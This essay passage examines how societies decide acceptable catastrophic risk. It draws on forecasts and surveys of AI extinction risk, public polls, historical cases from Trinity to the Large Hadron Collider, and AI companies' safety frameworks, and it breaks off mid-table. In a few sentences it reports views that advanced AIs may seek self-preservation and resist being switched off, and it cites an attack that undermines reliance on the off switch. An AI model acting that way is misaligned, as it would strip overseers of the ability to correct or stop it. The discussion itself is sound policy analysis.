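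The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues in *Politics and Expertise* (2021) that scientific advice cannot be neutral, because scientists make value judgements when they choose what to study, which methods to use and how to handle uncertainty. She proposes a science court in which experts with opposing views question one another in public before a jury of ordinary citizens. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz suggested a science court in the 1960s, but he wanted scientists to act as judges and rule only on the facts. Pamuk's version is better at exposing hidden choices. An expert who relied on nine of ten models, for example, would have to explain to the jury why they left out the tenth. Her court would be less useful for choosing between two probabilities that are both too small for anyone to check, and the jury could only consider objections that some expert had thought of.

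A legislature could keep the division of labour but make some of these choices itself. It could require the average rather than the median, specify whether an estimate must cover sabotage, and put the burden of proof on the laboratory. It could also require experts to publish the full range of their estimates and any dissenting views. But no law could anticipate every choice, and experts would still decide which models are credible enough to count. In the laboratory example, leaving out the tenth model would lower the average from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million, so requiring the average instead of the median would make no difference.

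## What experts estimate and what the public says it would accept

Having experts estimate the risk and everyone else set the limit works only if experts can make such estimates and other people have a limit in mind. Researchers have recently tested both conditions, mostly for risks from AI.

### Experts against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 80 experts on dangers such as AI, pathogens and nuclear war, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. They made forecasts alone and then argued in teams for several months, with cash prizes for accuracy and persuasive reasoning. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The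 debate barely narrowed the gap, although each group had seen the other's evidence.

The eightfold gap between the two groups' estimates matters under some risk limits but not others. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, 3% is about 1 in 2,600 a year and 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000. Britain's limit for a member of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year, so only the higher estimate exceeds it. Britain also has a much stricter criterion for large accidents. If that were extended to extinction, both estimates would be millions of times too high, so a legislature that adopted it wouldn't need to know which group was right.

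Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but the institute has checked the short-term ones. The superforecasters and the experts had both underestimated how fast AI would improve, and neither group was clearly more accurate overall. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI systems achieved it in July 2025. Anyone whose low estimate of extinction risk depended on slow progress now has a reason to raise it.

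### Why AI researchers disagree

Among AI researchers the range is much wider. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites estimates of an existential catastrophe from AI that run from 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster saw AI as a tool and tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the other expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, at least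 about a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety research. Some 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AIs with very different final goals will tend to seek the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that safety researchers need to explain their basic concepts better. But people may also study a danger because they already worry about it. People who know more astrological terms are more likely to believe in astrology, but that isn't evidence that astrology works. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

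Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten answered. Fewer than a dozen respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship that Field belonged to. The survey is therefore decent evidence of which beliefs go together but poor evidence of how many researchers hold them. Events can settle parts of the dispute. For example, the attack on Hugging Face counts against relying on the off switch.

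### Different catastrophes, different numbers

Panels also disagree because they are estimating different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The panel estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by late 2030 from each of 18 risks if governments and companies carried on as they were. The average estimate was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, which the panel ranked most severe. With practical precautions, the estimates stayed above 10% for five risks and did not fall below 5% for any.

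A catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of civilization, such as the collapse of democratic norms. At the official American value of $14.2 million for a statistical life, $100 billion is worth about 7,000 lives, so the test for money is about 140 times easier to meet than the test for deaths. A cyberattack that closed a country's banks could count as a catastrophe without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues accept that their categories may not be equivalent, and describe the percentages as summaries of belief. Taken literally, they would be startling. If each of the 24 risks had a 5% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years, even with precautions, would be:

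1 − 0.95<sup>24</sup> = 71%

The risks overlap heavily, so the panel's combined figure would have to be lower, but nobody asked the panellists for one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses a much higher threshold, more than 10% of humanity killed within five years. In May and June 2026 the institute asked experts for forecasts under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe from AI.

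| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute also asked about a smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, which allows a fairer comparison with the Delphi study. The median expert gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050, and a one in four chance of happening by 2031 if it happened at all, which implies about a 15% chance by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability to one risk alone, out of 24, even though its death threshold for a catastrophe was 20,000 times as high.

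Some of the difference comes from the intangible harms in the Delphi definition. Some comes from Saeri and colleagues reporting averages, which a few very high answers can raise, while the institute reports medians. The choice of panel probably matters too. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT's summary of the Delphi study, lists risk managers from banks and other large companies, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, academics and policymakers. Most of them work on AI risk, and people who think the subject is nonsense are unlikely to answer three rounds of questions about it. Many panellists also co-wrote the paper. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues say it had no influence on the results.

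MIT argues that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. This seems right even if the panel greatly overestimated the risk, because 10% over five years is about 1 in 50 a year, a hundred times the British limit for an accident that kills 50 people.

Forecasts like these also include a guess about what governments will do. Some of the institute's forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If a forecaster puts the risk at 1% because she expects governments to step in, an official who takes that 1% as a reason to do nothing would make her forecast too low.

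### What Australians said they would accept

Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports the clearest attempt to ask the public for its limit. Michael Noetel is a psychologist at the University of Queensland and one of the main authors of the Delphi study. In the university's 2025 survey of 933 Australians:

- 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation;
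- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay;
- about half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe even if AI would solve climate change and add 20 years to people's lives.

The first result is the weakest, because people give up nothing by saying that AI should be as safe as flying. "Expect" can also mean either "demand" or "predict", and Noetel paraphrases the questions rather than quoting them. The question about delay involves a trade-off. Suppose, as before, that each year of delay results in 6 million deaths and that a catastrophe would kill everyone.

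Lives lost to a ten-year delay: 6 million × 10 = 60 million

Lives saved on average: 4.5% × 8 billion = 360 million

Even a 50-year delay would cost only 300 million lives. Ines would therefore have sided with the majority both times, and so would Tom.

They would answer the 1% question differently. Someone with 40 years left to live who takes the gamble loses 0.4 years of life on average and gains almost 20, so Bostrom's simplest calculation would favour taking it. Half of the respondents refused, as Tom would. Some may have misjudged the odds, and others may have been thinking of their grandchildren. The survey also can't show which answer most people would give, because even a perfectly random sample of 933 people has a margin of error of about three points.

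In Noetel's question about delay, people had to assume a 5% risk, which many of them may not have believed. In October 2025 Roy Morgan (2025), an Australian polling company, asked 1,413 people by text message whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades, and 75% said no. The two results are compatible, because Noetel's question measures how people would respond to a given danger and Roy Morgan's measures whether they think the danger exists. The 80% is therefore evidence of how much risk Australians would accept, and doesn't show that they fear extinction.

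Public opinion may also have changed since the survey. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the survey's technical report to 26 November 2025, months before the Hugging Face attack.

### Testing the 4,000-fold gap

Noetel compares the demand for aviation-level safety with forecasts of AI risk and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times too dangerous. He cites a 1 in 30 million chance of death per flight, about 150 airline deaths a year, and a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Dividing 2% by 1 in 30 million gives 600,000, but that compares the risk of a single flight with the risk from 75 years of AI.

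The published figure seems to come from a sounder comparison, between deaths per year. Noetel says the risk is like five Dreamliners crashing every day, which would kill about 600,000 people a year, or 4,000 times 150. The medians of the 2022 superforecasters lead to nearly the same number. They gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction and a 2.13% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity, which includes extinction. Counting the lesser catastrophes as 800 million deaths each:

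Extinction: 0.38% × 8 billion = 30 million

Lesser catastrophes: 1.75% × 800 million = 14 million

44 million ÷ 75 years = about 590,000 a year

So the arithmetic holds up using the lower of the two sets of forecasts. Noetel describes the forecasters behind the 2% to 12% range as people with proven track records in prediction tournaments. That description fits the superforecasters, who gave the 2% figure, better than the AI experts, who gave the 12% figure.

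However, the size of the gap depends on what people mean by "as safe as flying". An average of 590,000 deaths a year means that each person on Earth has about a 1 in 13,500 chance of dying in an AI catastrophe each year. The table compares this risk with three possible meanings of the phrase.

| Meaning of "as safe as flying" | Yearly limit for one person | AI risk against the limit |
|---|---|---|
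| AI kills no more people than airlines do | 1 in 53 million | 4,000 times too high |
| A year of AI is as safe as taking four flights | 1 in 7.5 million | 550 times too high |
| Each use of AI is as safe as one flight, for someone who uses it ten times a day | 1 in 8,200 | Under the limit |

The last meaning is the literal equivalent of a risk per flight, but it is perverse because it would allow more danger as more people used AI. Most respondents probably meant something closer to the first. If so, AI would still be 40 times too dangerous even if the superforecasters had overestimated the risk a hundredfold. But the 150 airline deaths come from accident records, while the 590,000 come from guesses about a century in which, according to the same forecasts, the most likely number of such deaths is zero.

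### Who people want to set the limit

Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts who should manage the risks of advanced AI. More than half of each group chose international treaties, intergovernmental organizations and NGOs, while only about 26% of the voters and 15% of the experts chose technology companies. Voters were warier of national governments than experts were.

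The most popular answer combined bodies that have little in common. Voters in a democracy can remove a government that signed a treaty, but nobody elects an NGO. People who picked this answer may have wanted a binding treaty, or just anyone other than Congress. The result is good evidence that respondents don't want to leave the matter to companies, but weak evidence that they support any particular international body. The expert half of the survey is weaker still, because only 120 of the 8,000 researchers invited took part, despite the offer of a $50 gift card.

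Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that voters rated the dangers of AI as more likely and more damaging than experts did, and wanted slower development. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found the opposite when it asked about the chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Members of the public put it at 35%, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. The results don't strictly conflict, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about 18 scenarios and the institute asked for the probability of one broadly defined event. But they should make us hesitate before accepting either Breyer's view that the public is overanxious or Porter and Gibbons's view that it is complacent.

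AI policy specialists also generally agree that neither companies nor governments alone should set thresholds for advanced AI, according to *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). In autumn 2024 the OECD, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the University of Oxford invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements about such thresholds, and 166 took part. The experts wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce, and warned that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay under a limit.

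Participants in the study by Schuett and colleagues did not agree on how to justify a particular limit. The statements put to them covered cost-benefit analysis, expert opinion, limits from other industries and people's preferences, much the same methods that Starr and his critics debated decades earlier. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never directly asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and that their questions may have implied that they are. Some participants still doubted that thresholds are a good idea, because nobody has a reliable way to estimate the risks.

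The same project held an open public consultation. The participants were self-selected, and there were so few that the paper names them all in an appendix of about two pages. The consultation could bring up an argument the experts had missed, but it can't show how common any view is.

### What a survey answer can authorise

People who tell a pollster they would accept a 1% risk have not consented to one. They made no binding agreement and had no way to insist that the climate be fixed first. If the Australian government licensed a dangerous AI project because half of the respondents hadn't refused a 1% risk, it would be disregarding the other half, who did refuse. Even a perfect sample of Australians would represent only 27 million people, about a third of 1% of those exposed.

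Polls are more useful for undermining a claim to public support. A company that says people want cures badly enough to accept the risk is making a factual claim, and the Queensland answers are evidence against it. If half of respondents refuse the risk, the company cannot say that any reasonable person would agree.

A legislature, by contrast, already has authority over its own citizens and can use polls to learn what they value. Most poll respondents wanted more caution. In Noetel's survey, 72% wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation, and only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* (Calabrese, 2026) reports a January 2026 poll of 2,010 Australians in which many thought the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. The foundation that commissioned the poll was campaigning for AI safety,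 but the results point in the same direction as those from Queensland.

Polls are much less useful for setting a number. If 94% of the Queensland sample wanted aviation-level safety and half did not refuse a 1% risk, at least 44% did both. On the strictest reading in the table, aviation-level safety allows a total risk of about 1.4 in a million over 75 years, and 1% is some 7,000 times higher. These people may not have been confused, because the aviation question included no benefit in return for extra risk, while the other included a stable climate and 20 more years of life. As Fischhoff and his colleagues argued, people accept options rather than risks, so a legislature that wanted a number from the public would first have to say what the risk was for.

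Only 9% of Australians had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan, according to a January poll commissioned by the Minderoo Foundation (2026). People can know what they care about without knowing which agency handles it, but they can hardly say whether they would trust an agency they have never heard of to enforce a limit.

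## When scientists judged the danger of their own work

Before the recent surveys of how much catastrophic risk people would accept, scientists planning a possibly dangerous experiment usually estimated the danger themselves and then decided whether it was small enough. Physicists did this for the first atomic bomb and for particle colliders, and biologists did it for genetic engineering until a city council intervened. These cases are the closest we have to a test of letting experts decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

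### The bomb and the atmosphere

Some physicists in the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, worried that an explosion might start a chain reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. They calculated that it would not, and in July 1945 the project exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test in New Mexico. Three of the physicists, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, wrote up the analysis the following year.

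In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller thought it unreasonable to expect a nuclear bomb to start a self-sustaining reaction in the air's nitrogen, and thought a fire that consumed the entire atmosphere even less likely. They mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and they wanted further work because their argument had no satisfactory experimental basis. They gave no figure for the risk. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent finds their argument convincing in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003).

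The only figure comes from Arthur Compton, who led the project's research in Chicago. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported in a magazine that Compton had decided to call off the test if the chance of a global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculation had come out slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, his limit allowed:

3/1,000,000 × 2.3 billion = 6,900 expected deaths

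The war was killing more people than that every week, so Ines could defend the limit if she thought the bomb would shorten the war. Tom would reject it.

Compton probably had no calculation behind the number. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist at Los Alamos, the project's bomb laboratory, said through a colleague in 2000 that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Kent agrees that nobody could have derived such a figure, but thinks Compton probably did give it to Buck, since he never corrected her. If so, one man privately decided how much risk to take with everyone's life, and the public learned of it fourteen years later. Kent knows of no controversy after the article appeared. By 2003 the Los Alamos library had stopped giving the public access to the physicists' analysis, which it had once posted online.

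The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but American weapons designers later made a serious mistake in a similar calculation. On 1 March 1954 they tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain that the designers' model of the reactions left out one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, white ash fell for several hours on a Japanese trawler eighty to ninety miles away. The 23 men on board suspected what it was only after they had become ill, and one of them died.

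Bravo never threatened humanity, but the Trinity physicists could have made the same kind of mistake. Their conclusion also depended on having considered every reaction that mattered, which the Bravo designers had failed to do even though they knew the stakes were high.

### Asilomar and the Cambridge review board

In 1974 leading biologists agreed to suspend some of their experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources. About 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss "appropriate ways to deal with the potential biohazards of this work", according to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They agreed to resume the experiments under safeguards. The National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, held public meetings,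 which its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* describes, before issuing guidelines in June 1976 for the research it funded.

Scientists had taken the unusual step of pausing their own work before anyone was hurt, but they had also kept the decision among themselves. Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, stayed away from Asilomar and sent an open letter accusing the biologists of taking over a decision that belonged to the public. The group's magazine later argued, in *Dealing With Experts*, that publications, appointments and business prospects give some scientists different benefits and risks from those of most working people. Historians and sociologists of science have made similar complaints, and Botelho (2019), in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era*, looks to Cambridge, Massachusetts, for an alternative.

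Harvard planned to build a special laboratory for this research in Cambridge, and the city council held two crowded hearings on the plan in June and July 1976. At one hearing, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, told Harvard's scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room didn't understand their abbreviations (MIT, *Hypothetical Risk*, 1976). The council then voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the more hazardous experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported, and asked for a board to review them. It later extended the moratorium by three months, then by 30 days.

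The city manager, James Sullivan (1976), explained in a letter to the council how he had chosen the board. He rejected a mixture of supporters and opponents, because they would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of biologists. He wrote that the issue had come before the council because scientists disagreed, and that it would be extremely difficult to find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds.

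Sullivan instead named nine residents, none of whom did research in the field: a former mayor, a former city councillor, a structural engineer, an environmental policy scholar, a member of a neighbourhood committee, a nun from a Catholic hospital, a public health nurse and two doctors, one of whom was the city's health commissioner. He asked them to consider whether the experiments might harm public health in the city, and let them request laboratory plans, hire consultants with his approval and answer questions from citizens.

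The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would, according to a 2026 article in the local newspaper Cambridge Day. In December 1976 its members agreed that the research should go ahead under the federal guidelines, with extra conditions. Universities would have to train all laboratory staff in safety, add a community representative to their safety committees, and investigate and report unusual illnesses among workers. The board also wanted stricter containment for one class of experiments.

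Scientists on both sides praised the board. In *DNA, Eventually*, an article in the student newspaper, Dalton reported that George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, said the board had "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, had one reservation. He thought the stricter containment was good enough for a more dangerous class of experiments.

In February 1977 the council voted down Vellucci's proposal to ban the research, then voted 9 to 0 to make the board's recommendations law, though the mayor recorded his protest. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) also created a permanent committee to inspect laboratories, banned the most hazardous experiments and imposed a fine of $200 a day for violations. The health commissioner could close a laboratory that broke the rules.

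The board started from the federal guidelines and took its additional conditions from other reviews, including one at the University of Michigan, rather than estimating the risk independently. Its work therefore doesn't prove that lay people can judge biological hazards without expert help. But specialists on both sides respected its decision, and the officials who finally approved the risk were elected by residents near the laboratories.

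Cambridge residents were not the only people at risk. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that one councillor, Barbara Ackerman, argued against a ban by saying it would lead scientists to work "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. A dangerous organism that escaped in Cambridge could also have reached Belmont, where nobody had a vote on the ordinance.

The delay did not set research back much. It lasted seven months, and Harvard's new laboratory would not have been ready before May 1977 anyway, although MIT already had some laboratories ready. In 1981 the council extended the rules to private companies, and about 130 now hold permits in the city. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, describe the ordinance as the most restrictive in the country and argue that it unexpectedly created a good environment for business. Companies also came to be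 near Harvard and MIT, so the ordinance was not the only reason for the growth. But the case is strong evidence against the claim that public control necessarily drives research away.

### "A comfortable margin of error"

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, was preparing to run the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Newspapers reported fears that it might destroy the Earth. Physicists looked most closely at the danger from strangelets, hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of their own kind until nothing else was left.

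Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger, one led by Wit Busza and the other by Arnon Dar. Both had theoretical reasons to think such particles impossible or harmless. They also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays cause similar collisions. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it, and astronomers don't see stars turning into strange matter. The physicists used facts like these to calculate upper bounds, the largest risks that the evidence could not rule out. The table gives some of these bounds for the collider's planned ten-year life, with the expected deaths in a world of 6 billion people if the true risk equalled the bound.

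| Review | Upper bound | How the physicists described it | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dar's group, main bound | 1 in 50 million | "safe and stringent" | 120 |
| Busza's group, first version, weakest bound | about 1 in 10,000 | "a comfortable margin of error" | 600,000 |
| Busza's group, revised version, weakest bound | about 1 in 100,000 | no judgement | 60,000 |

Kent criticised the physicists for calling these numbers reassuring without asking how low a risk would have to be to be acceptable. He doubted that any government would have authorised the collider if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people, and a small chance of killing everyone, with the same expected deaths, seemed to him at least as bad. Dar's group also wrote that its bound made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But the bound allowed a risk of up to 1 in 50 million every ten years,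 and if the risk were that high, the Earth would probably be destroyed over the 50 million such periods in that time.

After Kent complained, Busza's group removed its reassuring phrases and said that it would not try to decide what limit was acceptable. But Kent understood that the US government had approved the collider partly because of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still sent readers to the uncorrected paper. The public could read the reviews, which it could not do before Trinity, but they contained a serious mistake.

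The physicists had a partial defence, because an upper bound is not an estimate and the true risk may well have been zero. The leader of the European group told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. The result, 120, is not the expected number of deaths, and Kent did not claim it was. The physicists had offered the bound as sufficient reassurance by itself, so it was fair to ask what would follow if the risk were that high. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) adds that the flaws in the reviews don't imply that the collider was likely to destroy the Earth. Busza's group fell back on its theoretical arguments, which Kent did not dispute.

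Kent also suggested a limit consistent with British policy on radioactive waste, which capped the yearly risk of an accident that would typically kill about five people at one in a million. If the tolerable risk falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the yearly limit for killing 6 billion is about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>. That is over a thousand times stricter than the 1 in 800 billion that follows from HSE's criterion for large accidents. Counting future generations made his limit ten million times stricter again. He conceded that the benefits of research might justify a looser limit.

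People involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, discussed a much looser standard called the asteroid test. It permits any artificial risk of extinction smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, which is about one in a billion a year. Kent answered that natural dangers don't entitle anyone to add avoidable ones. Everyone alive today will probably die of natural causes within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year couldn't defend itself by pointing out that natural causes kill far more.

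### When the argument is less reliable than the number

Ord and his colleagues identify a problem that would remain even if everybody agreed on a limit. Suppose that a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The argument may contain a mistake, and then the figure means little. The full calculation is:

chance of disaster = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

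They suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and that, if it is, the chance of disaster is also 1 in 1,000:

(1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) = about 1 in 1,000,000

The risk is a thousand times higher than the report stated. With 8 billion people alive, that raises the expected deaths from 8 to about 8,000, the same as in the experiment Ines and Tom disagreed about.

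A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of them if all received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The analysis by Dar's group needed about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give about a 0.3% chance overall. The Brookhaven reviews also had a gap. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody could observe a planet that had not survived. After correcting for this, they still found a risk below one in a trillion a year.

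The weak part of the calculation is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. A mistake in a safety argument doesn't make the experiment dangerous. If that chance were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total risk would be only two in a billion, twice the report's figure. Ord and colleagues admit we have very little idea what the number should be, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a low one. That seems right for a new experiment that could kill everyone. Still, their calculation is a reason to distrust very small risk estimates, not evidence that the real risk is one in a million.

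When CERN's reviewers assessed the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano asked whether it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They gave three reasons to think it would not. Black holes that small should decay almost at once. Any that did not decay would probably keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. Even if that reasoning failed, black holes that could quickly consume the Earth would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

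All three arguments depend on related physics, so they could fail together, but relying on three is still safer than relying on one. Giddings and Mangano published no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, mentioned figures below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>. By the formula above, a number that small does not help in deciding whether to run the machine.

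Ord and colleagues thought the review thorough but wanted a group that included people from outside physics to do more work before the collider started. They recommended having one team estimate the risk and another try to show that the danger was real. CERN started the collider in September 2008, although opponents had gone to court to stop it.

### What survival can prove

None of these experiments caused a catastrophe, so it's tempting to say that the scientists' judgement has a good record. But suppose that Trinity, recombinant DNA and the two colliders had each carried a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone, which nobody would call safe. The chance of surviving all four would still have been:

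0.99<sup>4</sup> = 96%

Even if each of the four cases had carried a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving all of them would have been 66%. So surviving all four is close to what we should expect whether the scientists were careful or reckless. Looking back also distorts the evidence, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom gave. The Cambridge board also can't claim that it was right merely because no epidemic followed.

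Some evidence avoids the problem that only survivors can observe the outcome. If an engineered organism had killed thousands of people, others would have lived to report it, so the absence of any known public health crisis from recombinant DNA in fifty years is good evidence that ordinary accidents are rare. It is weaker evidence about the risk of a worldwide catastrophe. The Castle Bravo nuclear test also left witnesses, and it counts against the physicists' judgment. Astronomers would survive the disappearance of a white dwarf, so Giddings and Mangano's third argument is better than an argument from the Earth's survival.

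On this evidence, the scientists' central claims about nature have held up well, but the scientists were much worse at judging how much risk was acceptable. Compton's limit has no known basis, and Busza's group withdrew its judgement as soon as a colleague questioned it. The experts who found the mistakes at Brookhaven did not work on the collider and had little reason to want it to run.

The cases therefore give some support to letting experts estimate a risk, provided that independent experts try to refute the estimate, but very little to letting experts decide how much risk to accept. Cambridge is the only case in which elected representatives set the conditions, and they acted only because local scientists had raised the alarm. Kent wanted societies to agree on acceptable limits long before anyone proposes an experiment that might exceed them, in debates that include experts with no stake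 in the result. No government had set such a limit for colliders when CERN started its machine.

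## How AI companies have set and changed their own limits

Unlike the physicists at CERN, the largest AI companies have written some limits for themselves in advance, in documents they call safety frameworks. A company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold for it. It tests new models for that ability and promises extra safeguards for any model that reaches the threshold.

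### The risk behind a capability threshold

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI may release such a model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or badly injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but it doesn't define "sufficiently".

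An example with invented numbers shows what that word leaves open. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use the model to make a weapon, and the safeguards stop 99% of them. Each of the 10 who get through has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding because of the model's help, and a successful attack would kill a million people on average.

Chance of an attack: 10 × 1/100,000 = 0.01% a year

Expected deaths: 0.01% × 1,000,000 = 100 a year

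If the safeguards stopped 99.9% of attempts, expected deaths would fall to 10 a year, and if they stopped 90%, expected deaths would rise to 1,000. An executive who decides that 99% is good enough has therefore accepted 100 expected deaths a year, even if nobody in the company calculated the figure. If Britain's criterion for large accidents were extended in proportion, it would allow an attack of this size a chance of only 1 in 100 million a year, so this risk is 10,000 times that limit.

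Koessler and colleagues used the same 0.01% figure in 2024 to illustrate how companies accept risks by releasing models. They found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. The closest thing they mention is Google's 2018 promise to go ahead with risky applications only where it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. They call this a very vague risk threshold.

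They recommend starting from the acceptable risk. If a company decided to allow at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack each year, the safeguards in the example would have to stop 99.9% of attempts. Because AI risk estimates are unreliable, they want such numbers to inform decisions rather than determine them, and they consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the numbers. In established risk management, organizations also begin by choosing their criteria for acceptable risk, while they are still planning. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes this step and finds that AI companies' practices often depart from established methods.

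The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, defends capability thresholds as a compromise in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It argues that the computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, while risk itself is hard to estimate without accident records like aviation's. This is a good reason not to rely on a risk estimate alone, but a weaker reason for leaving the risk limit unstated, because anyone who judges a safeguard sufficient is already relying on a rough estimate. The Forum accepts that risk thresholds involve difficult value judgements and thinks companies should not settle them alone.

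### From the Seoul pledge to the current frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company could define its thresholds by abilities, risk estimates, safeguards or other factors, so it could keep the pledge without stating a probability.

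The results are hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes how three companies treated hacking as of July 2026.

| Company and date of framework | Threshold for hacking | What it says about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None, though it still tests for the ability | Safety is "a collective action problem" |
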